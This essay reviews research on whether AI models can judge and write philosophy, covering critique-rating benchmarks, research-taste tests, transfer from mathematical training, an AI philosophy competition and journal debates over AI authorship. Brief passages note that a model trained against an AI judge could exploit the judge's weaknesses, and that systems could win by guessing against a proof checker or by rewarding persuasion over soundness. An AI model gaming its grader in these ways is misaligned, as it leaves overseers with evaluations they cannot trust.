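In 2025, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can tell good arguments from bad ones on conceptual questions. This was possible because people can often judge an argument even when they can't judge its conclusion. The researchers collected 442 texts that each defend a position in areas such as ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI, along with 951 critiques of those texts, some written by people and others by language models. They then compared the models' ratings with 1,458 ratings from six experts.

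### How to rate a critique

The experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria. *Centrality* is how much the position would be weakened if the claims being criticised were false, and *strength* is how far the critique shows that they are false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z has a 75 per cent chance. A critique of X alone has a centrality of about a third, because if X is false, the chance of Z falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If the case against X is good but not decisive, the critique's strength might be 0.6. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.2, roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes.

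The experts also scored each critique on correctness, clarity, padding and whether it stuck to one issue. To get the overall score, the rater multiplies centrality by strength, then adjusts the result for these other ratings. An appeal to authority, such as objecting to dualism because "most philosophers reject dualism", has a strength of zero. A critique also scores badly if anyone who held the position would already have allowed for its point.

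A language model overrated a critique of one of the positions, an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" using characters from P. G. Wodehouse. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". The model rated this 0.9 and described the problem as a fundamental flaw. But the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and you could accept it even if you thought that nobody ought to do anything. A better critique would target the second premise, which guarantees that her moral beliefs are true. The model seems to have responded to the word "ought" without taking account of its role in the sentence.

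The researchers measured a model's error as its average penalty over pairs of critiques of the same position. A model gets no penalty for ranking a pair the same way as the expert. If it ranks them the other way round, the penalty is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if it ranks them equally, the penalty is half that gap. For example, the penalty for preferring a critique that the expert rated 0.3 to one rated 0.9 is 0.6. The penalty for swapping critiques rated 0.43 and 0.45 is only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert might have swapped them on another day.

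GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings lose half the gap on average, so the average gap must have been about 0.35, and GPT-5 lost about 23 per cent of that. This is much better than guessing but far from perfect. The weakest models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance.

These figures depend heavily on Cooper, who gave most of the ratings. To see how closely others agreed with her, at least four raters separately scored part or all of a set of 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. After the discussion, their scores were within 0.3 of one another on nearly all the critiques, including one whose conclusion some raters thought was right and others thought was wrong. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about.

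Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make anyone less free because only interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone born without legs free to walk but someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed mainly over how intuitive they found the example. A model that agreed with the other three would lose marks against Cooper's rating, so some of the error measured in this test is disagreement with one person.

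It can't all be, though. Oesterheld also rated 209 critiques. On these, using a broader measure that includes the other scores, his error against Cooper's ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. But Oesterheld works with Cooper on the same topics, and philosophers with a different background might have agreed with her less.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models can now reason at length before they answer. Developers train this ability mostly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers. Switching on extended reasoning made almost no difference to how well models judged arguments, though it should have helped if the skill carried over to conceptual questions.

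| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The researchers made ten such comparisons, some between separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model. Extended reasoning lowered the error by about 0.001 on average, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02. The researchers' best guess was that training on mathematics and code doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

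The comparison is too weak to support that guess. The basic prompt told models to think step by step, so a model with extended reasoning switched off would still write out some reasoning. Switching it off also doesn't undo the training, since Claude Opus 4.1 has the same parameters in both modes. If training on mathematics had made it a better judge of arguments, it would have been better in both modes, and comparing them would not have revealed the improvement.

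Two other results in the same data are more informative, but they conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which doesn't use extended reasoning, and two days later o3, which does. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.127 and o3 had 0.094. On the broader measure the figures were 0.338 and 0.236, a difference well outside the margins of error. The two models differ in other ways, but this is what you would expect if training in reasoning carried over. But OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 was a worse judge of arguments on both measures than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months before, even though o1 was far better at competition mathematics. So a company's reasoning models may judge arguments better than its other models, but mathematical ability doesn't reliably predict which of two companies' models will judge them better.

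### The 2026 models

Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the dataset to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings and combined it with two smaller tests, one on decision theory and one on whether a model's opinions are consistent (for example, whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone). Guessing scores 0 on the combined index, and the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 91, because human ratings are noisy. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and the researchers expected models to start approaching the limit on the rated arguments in about a year.

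Models have been getting better at judging arguments over the same period that they became extremely good at mathematics. This is some evidence against a widening gap between the two abilities. It is only weak evidence that training on mathematics caused the improvement in judging arguments, because developers were also building larger models and training them on more data of every kind.

Models have nearly mastered the checkable part of decision theory, but their judgement of arguments in decision theory and similar fields still falls short of the experts'. According to Epoch AI, the decision theory test has 407 questions with objectively correct answers about situations like Newcomb's problem. One might ask what evidential decision theory recommends when you and a copy of yourself each have to choose between two boxes. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the 407 right. Another 130 questions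 ask what the model itself favours, including whether it would take one box, and these don't count towards the index. For the rated arguments, Epoch AI reports the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The estimated limit is 85, and every model was still well below that.

Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort, so their results don't show whether extended reasoning has become more useful. A smaller experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, suggests that it may have. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it had to rate immediately and 0.050 when it could reason first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, the figures were 0.108 and 0.100. The experiment reported no margins of error, and it compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the 2025 test mostly compared a lot of reasoning with a little. Still, a reduction of almost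 a quarter for Opus is hard to reconcile with the view that what models learn from mathematics is useless for this task.

In the same experiment, training Qwen directly on the experts' ratings helped much more. In the longest run, 262 rated critiques were enough to cut its error on critiques of new positions from 0.111 to 0.053. Untrained, Qwen tended to score critiques too highly. In one set that the expert considered almost worthless, it gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29 per cent of the critiques written by models and 10 per cent of those written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it didn't come just from memorised phrases.

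Qwen probably learned Cooper's taste to some extent, but 262 examples are too few to teach a model to judge arguments from scratch. It must already have had most of the ability and lacked practice in applying it, or a clear indication of what the raters wanted. A few days of an expert's work supplied what was missing, which any mathematical training Qwen had received had not done.

### Choosing between research proposals

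Models did much worse on another test of judgement without an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them which of two proposals for AI safety experiments was better. This tests research taste, which depends partly on knowing which techniques tend to work, so it isn't a test of philosophy. But as in philosophy, nobody can look up the right answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. At first they barely agreed. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from a different pair had the same preference only 53 per cent of the time. For strongly held opinions after the discussion, this rose to 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues then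 kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable's result was only just distinguishable from chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. The human figure is also uncertain by about 9 points. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents and Opus 5 led the conceptual reasoning index that same month. There are too few pairs to rank the models against one another, but being strong on other tests wasn't enough to match the researchers. Fable improved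 from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning, but it was the only one of the five models tested this way that improved on both versions of the task.

Some of the trouble may be easy to fix. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on directness. Fable judged 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions correctly, which means it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable used few words and couldn't search the web, so neither the researchers nor Fable were at their best.

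### Training on mathematics and nothing else

Commercial models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of training on mathematics. That requires training copies of the same model in different ways. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, using only mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

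| Type of test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, medicine, programming and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday knowledge | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The two copies ended up about equally good at mathematics, but imitation severely worsened the model's performance on ordinary language tasks, while reinforcement learning improved it. The score of a third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, fell to 29.0 on the ordinary tasks. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models. Whether mathematical training carries over therefore depends on the kind of training.

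Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitating another model does, because it rewards some of the model's own attempts, so the model mostly keeps its way of writing. The copy trained with reinforcement learning mainly changed its use of logical words such as "but" and "so". The copy that imitated another model changed its use of all sorts of words, many of them irrelevant to the mathematics.

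The transfer to ordinary tasks is less impressive than it looks. About 60 per cent of the improvement came from a single test, which asks questions about a passage during a conversation. The untrained model scored only 10 per cent on this test, which suggests it often failed to answer in the expected form, and almost any training might have fixed that. All twelve tests also have answer keys, so the results don't measure transfer to questions without them.

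The experiment by Yin and colleagues is closer to the test we want because it measured open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. Mathematical training raised a small model's win rate, and training on open-ended requests helped about twice as much. This fits the result with Qwen and the rated critiques. Training on mathematics seems to help somewhat with tasks that have no checkable answers, and training on something closer to the task helps more.

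Neither experiment tested philosophy, though such a test wouldn't be hard to run. You could train one copy of a model on mathematics and another for equally long on something unrelated, such as translation, then ask both to rate Cooper's critiques. If the mathematical copy did clearly better, that would be the first good evidence that this training improves the assessment of philosophical arguments. It wouldn't show whether the model could think of good arguments itself, which is harder.

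### Choosing the methods that work elsewhere

Even if mathematical training doesn't make a model good at philosophy, success in mathematics might help us pick a model that is. Carl Shulman's plan is to find the way of reasoning that does best on checkable questions and use it for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog calls the competing ways of reasoning "epistemic constitutions". They could differ in how much weight they give to intuitions and simplicity, whether they prefer intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they extrapolate from what we can observe to what we can't. The tests would include forecasting and the physical sciences as well as mathematics. If several systems did well, we could combine their views.

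Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan. If the methods that work best where we can check the results don't work for philosophy, it's hard to see how we could be sure that an AI system had got philosophy right.

The contest may not test the settings that matter. A system that gives too little weight to simplicity will make bad forecasts and lose, but no forecast or theorem depends on whether to trust the intuition that a surgeon mustn't kill one patient to save five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best two systems get 912 and 909 of 1,000 checkable questions right. Chance alone would move each score by about 9, so the contest doesn't show which system is better. If one system treats the surgeon intuition as evidence and the other explains it away, picking the higher scorer would decide an ethical question by a three-point difference on questions about subjects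 like the weather and prime numbers.

Mathematics could also reward the wrong method. A system could win a mathematics contest by guessing wildly and letting the proof checker Lean discard the failures, but it would be hopeless at philosophy, which has no such checker. Forecasting is a better test in this respect because a forecaster has to commit to an answer before anyone can check it. If developers try Shulman's plan, they should probably also make the systems do mathematics without a proof checker.

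Readers of the essay suggested repairs in the discussion that Forethought published with it. One said that if we know how philosophy differs from checkable subjects, we can reason about how to adjust for the difference instead of simply extrapolating. Someone replied that we could also test the systems on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. The first reader thought this was an improvement but said we can also ask whether the rules a system follows seem plausible in themselves. Deciding which philosophical answers to mark as right already requires a view about how to do philosophy. Both repairs seem worth making, but they bring back the human philosophical judgement that the contest was supposed to make unnecessary.

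In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Shulman said that AI could make it much easier to use the processes by which science and prediction markets correct themselves, such as cross-examination and forecasting, and could apply them to every subject, including philosophy. If that worked, he expected people's views to converge strongly. Dai answered that we understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and that the methods people use in the two don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both.

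Someone replied that Dai is good at philosophy and also at programming and cryptography, and asked whether that was a coincidence or whether both come from being intelligent and thinking carefully. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful to survive in their field, and many are much better at it than Dai, but most aren't particularly good philosophers. Dai suspected that they lack "good philosophical intuitions". Many of them may just not be interested in philosophy, which wouldn't be evidence about their ability. Dai answered that a lack of interest in philosophy is itself a philosophical mistake. That doesn't seem to settle the question, since people can be good at things that bore them.

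Dai went further in another discussion, arguing that developers can push AI very hard in science because experiments and real-world results tend to stop research from going badly wrong, but that philosophy has no such safeguard. The other participant expected AI systems to end up with roughly human abilities in every area, because the way developers produce them will resemble how humans came about. Dai agreed that this was possible, since humans acquired philosophical ability without anyone knowing how, but thought it risky to rely on. It would be hard to tell whether a system that seemed to be helping with philosophy really was.

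The tests of judgement give each side some support. The models that are best at checkable tasks are generally better at rating arguments, which you wouldn't expect if mathematics and philosophy had nothing in common. But the match is loose, and Shulman's plan needs a close one. In August, Fable 5 was ahead of Anthropic's other models on many general benchmarks. Someone who picked it for that reason would have got the best judge of research proposals, though one only just better than chance. They would not have got the best model on the conceptual reasoning index, where Opus 5 came first. This is only a rough trial of the plan, because these models are finished products and not rival methods of reasoning.

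Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan that doesn't rely on mathematics. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Training Qwen on expert ratings is a small first step of this kind, though the experimenters expected that a model trained to score well with such a judge would exploit the judge's weaknesses.

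The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and one of the essay's readers saw no reason to believe they can. In chess, checking that a move is the best one can be as hard as finding it, because you have to consider every reply. A philosophical argument also has to survive replies that nobody has made yet. The rated critiques give the assumption only limited support, because their average score was a little over 0.3 and they mostly show that experts can agree on which arguments are weak. Recognising an argument better than any you could make yourself is a different skill, and the graders would need more of it with each generation.

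## AI-written philosophy before human judges

Experts have tested how well AI systems judge single critiques, but writing a whole essay is harder because the writer has to choose a question, find an argument and anticipate the objections that matter. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell set this task in the first AI Philosophy Competition, in autumn 2026. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of the text, though people could guide it, and entrants had to report how they produced each essay.

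Entries closed on 31 October, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. Forethought is paying for the prizes of $3,000 for the best essay, smaller sums for second and third place, and $5,000 for creative methods. According to Weinberg, the organisers want to gauge what AI can do in philosophy "in a way transparent to the philosophical community".

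### What the result could show

If the judges think the best essay is as good as a paper in a leading journal, we will know that AI can sometimes produce such work with limited help, but not how often. Suppose a model writes one good essay in every 200 attempts. An entrant who generated 600 essays would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one good one, but would then have to find it. Lean can do that sorting in mathematics, but in philosophy a person has to do it, and that takes a lot of philosophical skill. The reports on method should help, as long as entrants disclose how many essays they discarded.

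The competition has no human-written essays for comparison, and the judges know that AI wrote most of what they are reading. Some may mark the essays down for that, and others may be too easily impressed.

A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 337 results came from models that the public couldn't use. Even if the judges dislike every essay, the best mathematical systems might still be good at philosophy.

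A prize-winning essay on friendship or punishment would be more informative than one on a technical subject, because we already have reason to expect AI to do well in the parts of philosophy most like mathematics. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), Brian Leiter calls the judges good but thinks they lean towards technical areas such as formal epistemology, where language models might do better.

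An AI agent called Clips emailed Weinberg in October to say it had written an essay of about 2,300 words but couldn't enter it. The rules let autonomous agents compete only if a human "custodian" supplies a real name and handles the correspondence, and Clips didn't have one. It complained that the results would show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank, but the complaint has some merit, since a person who vouches for essays will probably vouch for the better ones.

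Another prize may allow a fairer comparison. In 2027 the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two prizes in the philosophy of mind, its traditional one and a one-off for which AI use is optional, according to *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg 2026). Entrants for the one-off prize must remove anything from their essays that would reveal whether they used AI, so judges could compare AI-assisted essays with the others without knowing which were which. Even so, if the AI-assisted essays did better, the reason might be that better philosophers had chosen to use AI.

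### Telling Dennett from a machine

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, reports the best-known blind test. The researchers further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten questions, then collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to identify his answer among the five. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing and the roughly 80 per cent the researchers had predicted.

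The experiment tested whether GPT-3 could sound like Dennett, which is different from reasoning well. GPT-3 often got long multiplication wrong, so a model can evidently pass for a philosopher in a short answer with hardly any mathematical ability. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether success in mathematics predicts success in philosophy.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a newer study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues had 16 philosophy scholars assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them over three years. The scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally objected to it on principle. They increasingly recognised its formal competence, but said it lacked the understanding, body and responsibility that real philosophy requires. Yet in the blind assessments, they credited AI's answers with kinds of originality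 that people usually associate with human philosophers.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the scholars didn't update their beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg suspects that, to some extent, the scholars defensively raised their standards. But their views aren't obviously inconsistent, since someone can think a chess program has found an original move without thinking it understands chess.

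The blind assessments are the more interesting result, but 16 people is very few. For example, if all 16 chose at random, 11 or more would pick AI's answers over a human's about one time in ten. Originality is also hard to judge blind, because a model may have taken an idea from a paper the judge hasn't read.

### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors and edited some of the prose. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. The journal named him as the only author, and the article mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements at the end.

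So Claude can write prose, and a good part of an argument, that a respected journal will print. But Goldstein decided what was worth arguing and caught at least some of the mistakes. The journal also had a reason to accept the article besides its quality. According to *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026), the journal wanted to start a debate, and its editor hoped the arguments would inform its policy on AI.

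They seem to have done so quickly, because the journal banned AI-authored content later that month. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's reasoning, which concerned the purpose of journals rather than the merits of the article. The journal argued that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that while people have many other ways to share knowledge, they have few other ways to identify talent.

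Most AI text reaches journals with less publicity. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University tried to estimate how much there is. He collected papers from two respected journals, *Ergo* and *Philosophers' Imprint*, and from two large online archives, and ran them through MELD, a program that scores short passages by whether they look more like AI or human writing. He set the cut-off so that MELD wrongly flagged 1 per cent of material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. MELD flagged about 12 per cent of published philosophy from 2026. If it still wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing and catches nearly all AI writing, the true figure is about 11 per cent.

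This is an estimate of "some AI assistance", and a different detector or cut-off would change it, as Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out. The estimate would include a paper that a philosopher wrote in Portuguese and a model translated. It therefore suggests that referees often accept AI-written prose, but it isn't evidence that they accept AI's ideas. It also means that anyone running a blind comparison from now on will have to make sure that humans wrote the human essays.

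### Refereeing an essay and refereeing a proof

If Lean verifies an ugly AI proof, such as OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a mathematician can accept it without enjoying or even understanding it. Nobody can verify a philosophical essay this way, so a reader's main evidence that the argument is sound is usually that they thought about it and found nothing wrong.

Judges' approval is weaker evidence that an essay is sound when the writing is more persuasive. Suppose half of all essays have a fatal flaw, and judges notice the flaw 80 per cent of the time when the prose is plain. Out of 100 plain essays, the judges pass the 50 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, so 83 per cent of those that pass are sound. If smoother prose leads judges to notice only 40 per cent of the flaws, they pass 30 flawed essays along with the 50 sound ones. More essays pass, but only about 63 per cent of them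 are sound.

Language models are very good at writing smooth prose. Seth Lazar, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, says that they can now produce "a superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one go, as Weinberg (2026) reports in *New*. Readers could once treat difficulty as a rough sign that an author had thought hard. Two readers of Daily Nous say that when they couldn't follow a passage in a paper, they used to assume that it made sense and that they could understand it with effort. With AI text, they no longer know whether there is anything to understand.

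Judges can somewhat reduce the influence of an essay's prose by listing the argument's premises and assessing only those, and Clay's prototype already records arguments in this form. Listing the premises would expose many gaps in arguments, but it can't completely separate persuasion from soundness, because whether a premise seems true often depends on how the essay presents it. For example, reducing Gettier's case to the premise "Smith doesn't know" removes the details about the job and the coins, which provide most of the reason to believe the premise.

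A slower method is to show the essay to people who disagree with it and see which of its arguments hold up. A published paper gets roughly this kind of scrutiny over the following decade, but the competition's judges have only three months.

Judges also get tired. Matthew Braham, commenting under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, compared his own marking of one question on 49 ethics exams with Claude's. He found that he had missed things, been harsh in some stretches and lenient in others, and been kinder to elegant handwriting. He thought Claude had done better. The answers were about 30 words long and Claude marked them against a model answer, so this doesn't show that Claude could judge a philosophy competition. But elegant prose could easily affect a judge of essays as elegant handwriting affected Braham.

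### Is human authorship evidence?

Braham was replying to a July 2026 post in which Eric Schwitzgebel argues that journals should reject philosophy written by AI. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he says readers don't have time to check everything, so they need evidence about which arguments are worth their attention. Expert authorship is one such piece of evidence, and publication in a good journal is another.

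Schwitzgebel thinks it matters that the expert wrote the sentences and didn't merely approve them. An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. Someone reviewing a model's draft will tend to accept words that are nearly right, so the result will differ from what that person would have written.

Dale Miller replied that this is a good reason to prefer human work among unpublished papers, but a weaker one among journal articles. He argued that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. A commenter, Grumpy Logician, answered that papers vary a lot even in the top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

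Which of them is right depends on how strict the referees are. If 20 per cent of human submissions and 5 per cent of AI submissions are worth reading, and referees accept 80 per cent of the good papers and 10 per cent of the rest, then about 67 per cent of published human papers will be worth reading, but only 30 per cent of published AI papers. Authorship would then still be very useful evidence of whether a published paper is worth reading. If referees accept only 1 per cent of the rest, the figures rise to 95 and 81 per cent. Authorship then matters much less, and it hardly matters if the referee is a proof checker.

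Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Four months later the question was no longer hypothetical, and mathematicians are working hard to understand the proof. But they had a proof checker's result before they spent that time. Braham also asked about a convincing AI solution to the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with conscious experience, but readers would have to spend the time before they could tell whether that solution was convincing. Schwitzgebel's argument seems right about that case, for now.

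His conclusion may not remain right, because it relies on his claim that human experts "think differently and better" than language models. If models improve until 30 per cent of their papers are worth reading, the same reasoning will favour AI papers over human ones. Authorship is only a substitute for checking quality directly, and how readers should use it depends on how good the models are.

Enforcing a rule about authorship is a separate problem. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but thinks journals would have to rely on pledges and editors' impressions without a public way to verify authorship. Trusted authors would then find it easier to publish, which would undermine anonymous review. AI detectors have improved enough to make this less worrying, but not all journals want them. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026)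 forbids its referees to share manuscripts with AI, including the detector Pangram, to protect authors' confidentiality.

Some philosophers have suggested that journals accept AI papers if a named human sponsors each one. Sponsors would be risking their reputations, so their support would restore some of the evidence Schwitzgebel wants. It would be weaker evidence than authorship, because a sponsor might agree with a draft uncritically, which is what worries him.

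### If philosophy isn't a stock of answers

Goldstein says he used Claude because his goal is to discover "new, important truths", and that using AI well leads to more of them. Dan Kaufman, whose complaint about piling up truths appears in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks this misunderstands philosophy. He says that credible disagreement has lasted for millennia on every significant philosophical question, and that theories keep coming back after supposedly being refuted. In his view, philosophy is much closer to literature than to science. It expresses a particular person's outlook and voice, so it matters where an idea came from. He also thinks that arguing with colleagues is part of the work, and that philosophers who sit alone with Claude are giving that up.

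Kaufman's main example of a returning theory is functionalism, which defines pain by its causes and effects, as Putnam once did. Kaufman says it was dead until AI revived it. Several readers pointed out that philosophers had defended it throughout and that it was the most popular view in the PhilPapers survey. Another reader made Russell's point that settled questions, such as whether matter is made of atoms, tend to leave philosophy.

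A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that philosophy can accumulate results even if it doesn't accumulate answers. For example, behaviourists held that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Putnam objected by imagining "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. We may not know which theory of the mind is right, but we know that behaviourists have to deal with this objection. Jimenez-Cordero thinks much of philosophy consists of testing views against objections and trying out variants, and expects AI to become superhuman at it because the main obstacle is the number of combinations.

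This seems to describe a lot of published philosophy well. But it makes the work sound more mechanical than it is, since someone had to think of counterexamples like the super-Spartans. When Drucker and Mahowald had language models produce counterexamples in repeated rounds, the models soon ran out of valid ones.

One can object to AI authors without sharing Kaufman's view of truth. Another reader observed that even if philosophers aim at truths, they may value working them out for themselves more than getting them faster. The BJPS policy describes philosophy as a subject "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at truths. That is a reason not to let AI do all the philosophy, but it isn't evidence that AI would do it badly. People also gain understanding from textbooks, and they might understand free will better after reading a clear AI essay than a muddled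 human one.

If Kaufman is right about voice, though, the competition will miss something important. A judge can decide whether an essay's argument is new and whether it answers the obvious objections. Success in mathematics might predict the ability to write such an essay, but few people would expect a talent for proofs to give a system a distinctive outlook on life.

### Graders who train better graders

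Developers could use philosophers' verdicts on essays to train better models. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" that would start with such verdicts and then have AI systems grade their successors. The first steps look feasible because Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students, so professional philosophers would at first be grading work worse than their own.

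After that, the plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, whose work many people can recognise as very good but very few of them could have written.

Parfit is a convenient example, because his readers now come to him knowing that other philosophers admire him. People are worse at judging new work of an unfamiliar kind. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, now one of the most admired books in philosophy, came out in 1739 and, in his own words, "fell dead-born from the press". Philosophers saw almost immediately that Gettier was right, but his paper is three pages long and makes one point against a definition everyone knew. So graders may be good at recognising a clever objection but bad at recognising a new way of thinking about a subject, and a system far better than us would presumably produce both.

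Graders don't have to be perfect for the ladder to work. If they pick the better of two candidate systems nine times out of ten, and all the steps are the same size, then ten rounds will average nine steps up and one down. The danger is a mistake that each generation passes on to the next. If human graders slightly prefer essays that consider every side without taking a position, the systems they train will inherit that bias and reward their successors for writing such essays, and nothing in the process would correct it.

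The most likely mistake of this kind is to reward persuasive writing. Suppose an essay's grade is the sum of its soundness and its persuasiveness, and that these are independent and normally distributed across systems. If both have the same standard deviation, then when you select systems with higher grades, half of the gain in grades comes from soundness. If persuasiveness has three times the standard deviation of soundness, only a tenth does, though grades rise just as steadily.

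Bentham's Bulldog sees two other ways the ladder could fail. At some point, a system might become no better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. There may also be no single direction of improvement, because the ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that enough competence would reveal which moral theory is true, as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution is, although biologists had fossils and living species to test their competence against.

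Graders would also find it hard to ignore an essay's conclusion consistently, as the plan requires. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, shows that the reasoning went badly wrong somewhere. Many philosophers would feel much the same about an argument that a surgeon should kill one patient to save five, but a utilitarian grader might give it full marks.

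The essay's suggestion to train several systems separately and trust them where they converge could help with this. For example, one ladder could begin with Kantian graders and another with utilitarian graders. If the systems at the top of both ladders reached the same view about the surgeon, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to an inherited taste.

Developers could also test the ladder before relying on it. They could have first-year students grade philosophy essays, train a model on those grades, and ask professional philosophers whether the model's essays are better than the students' own. Or they could test it in mathematics by starting with a grader who often makes mistakes, letting each generation grade the next without a proof checker, and using Lean only at the end to check whether the later systems really prove more. DeepSeek's success with a fallible grader on olympiad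 problems suggests this might work. If the ladder failed in mathematics, there would be little reason to try it in philosophy. Success would be less informative, because mathematicians mostly agree on what the initial graders should reward, while Kantians and utilitarians often don't.
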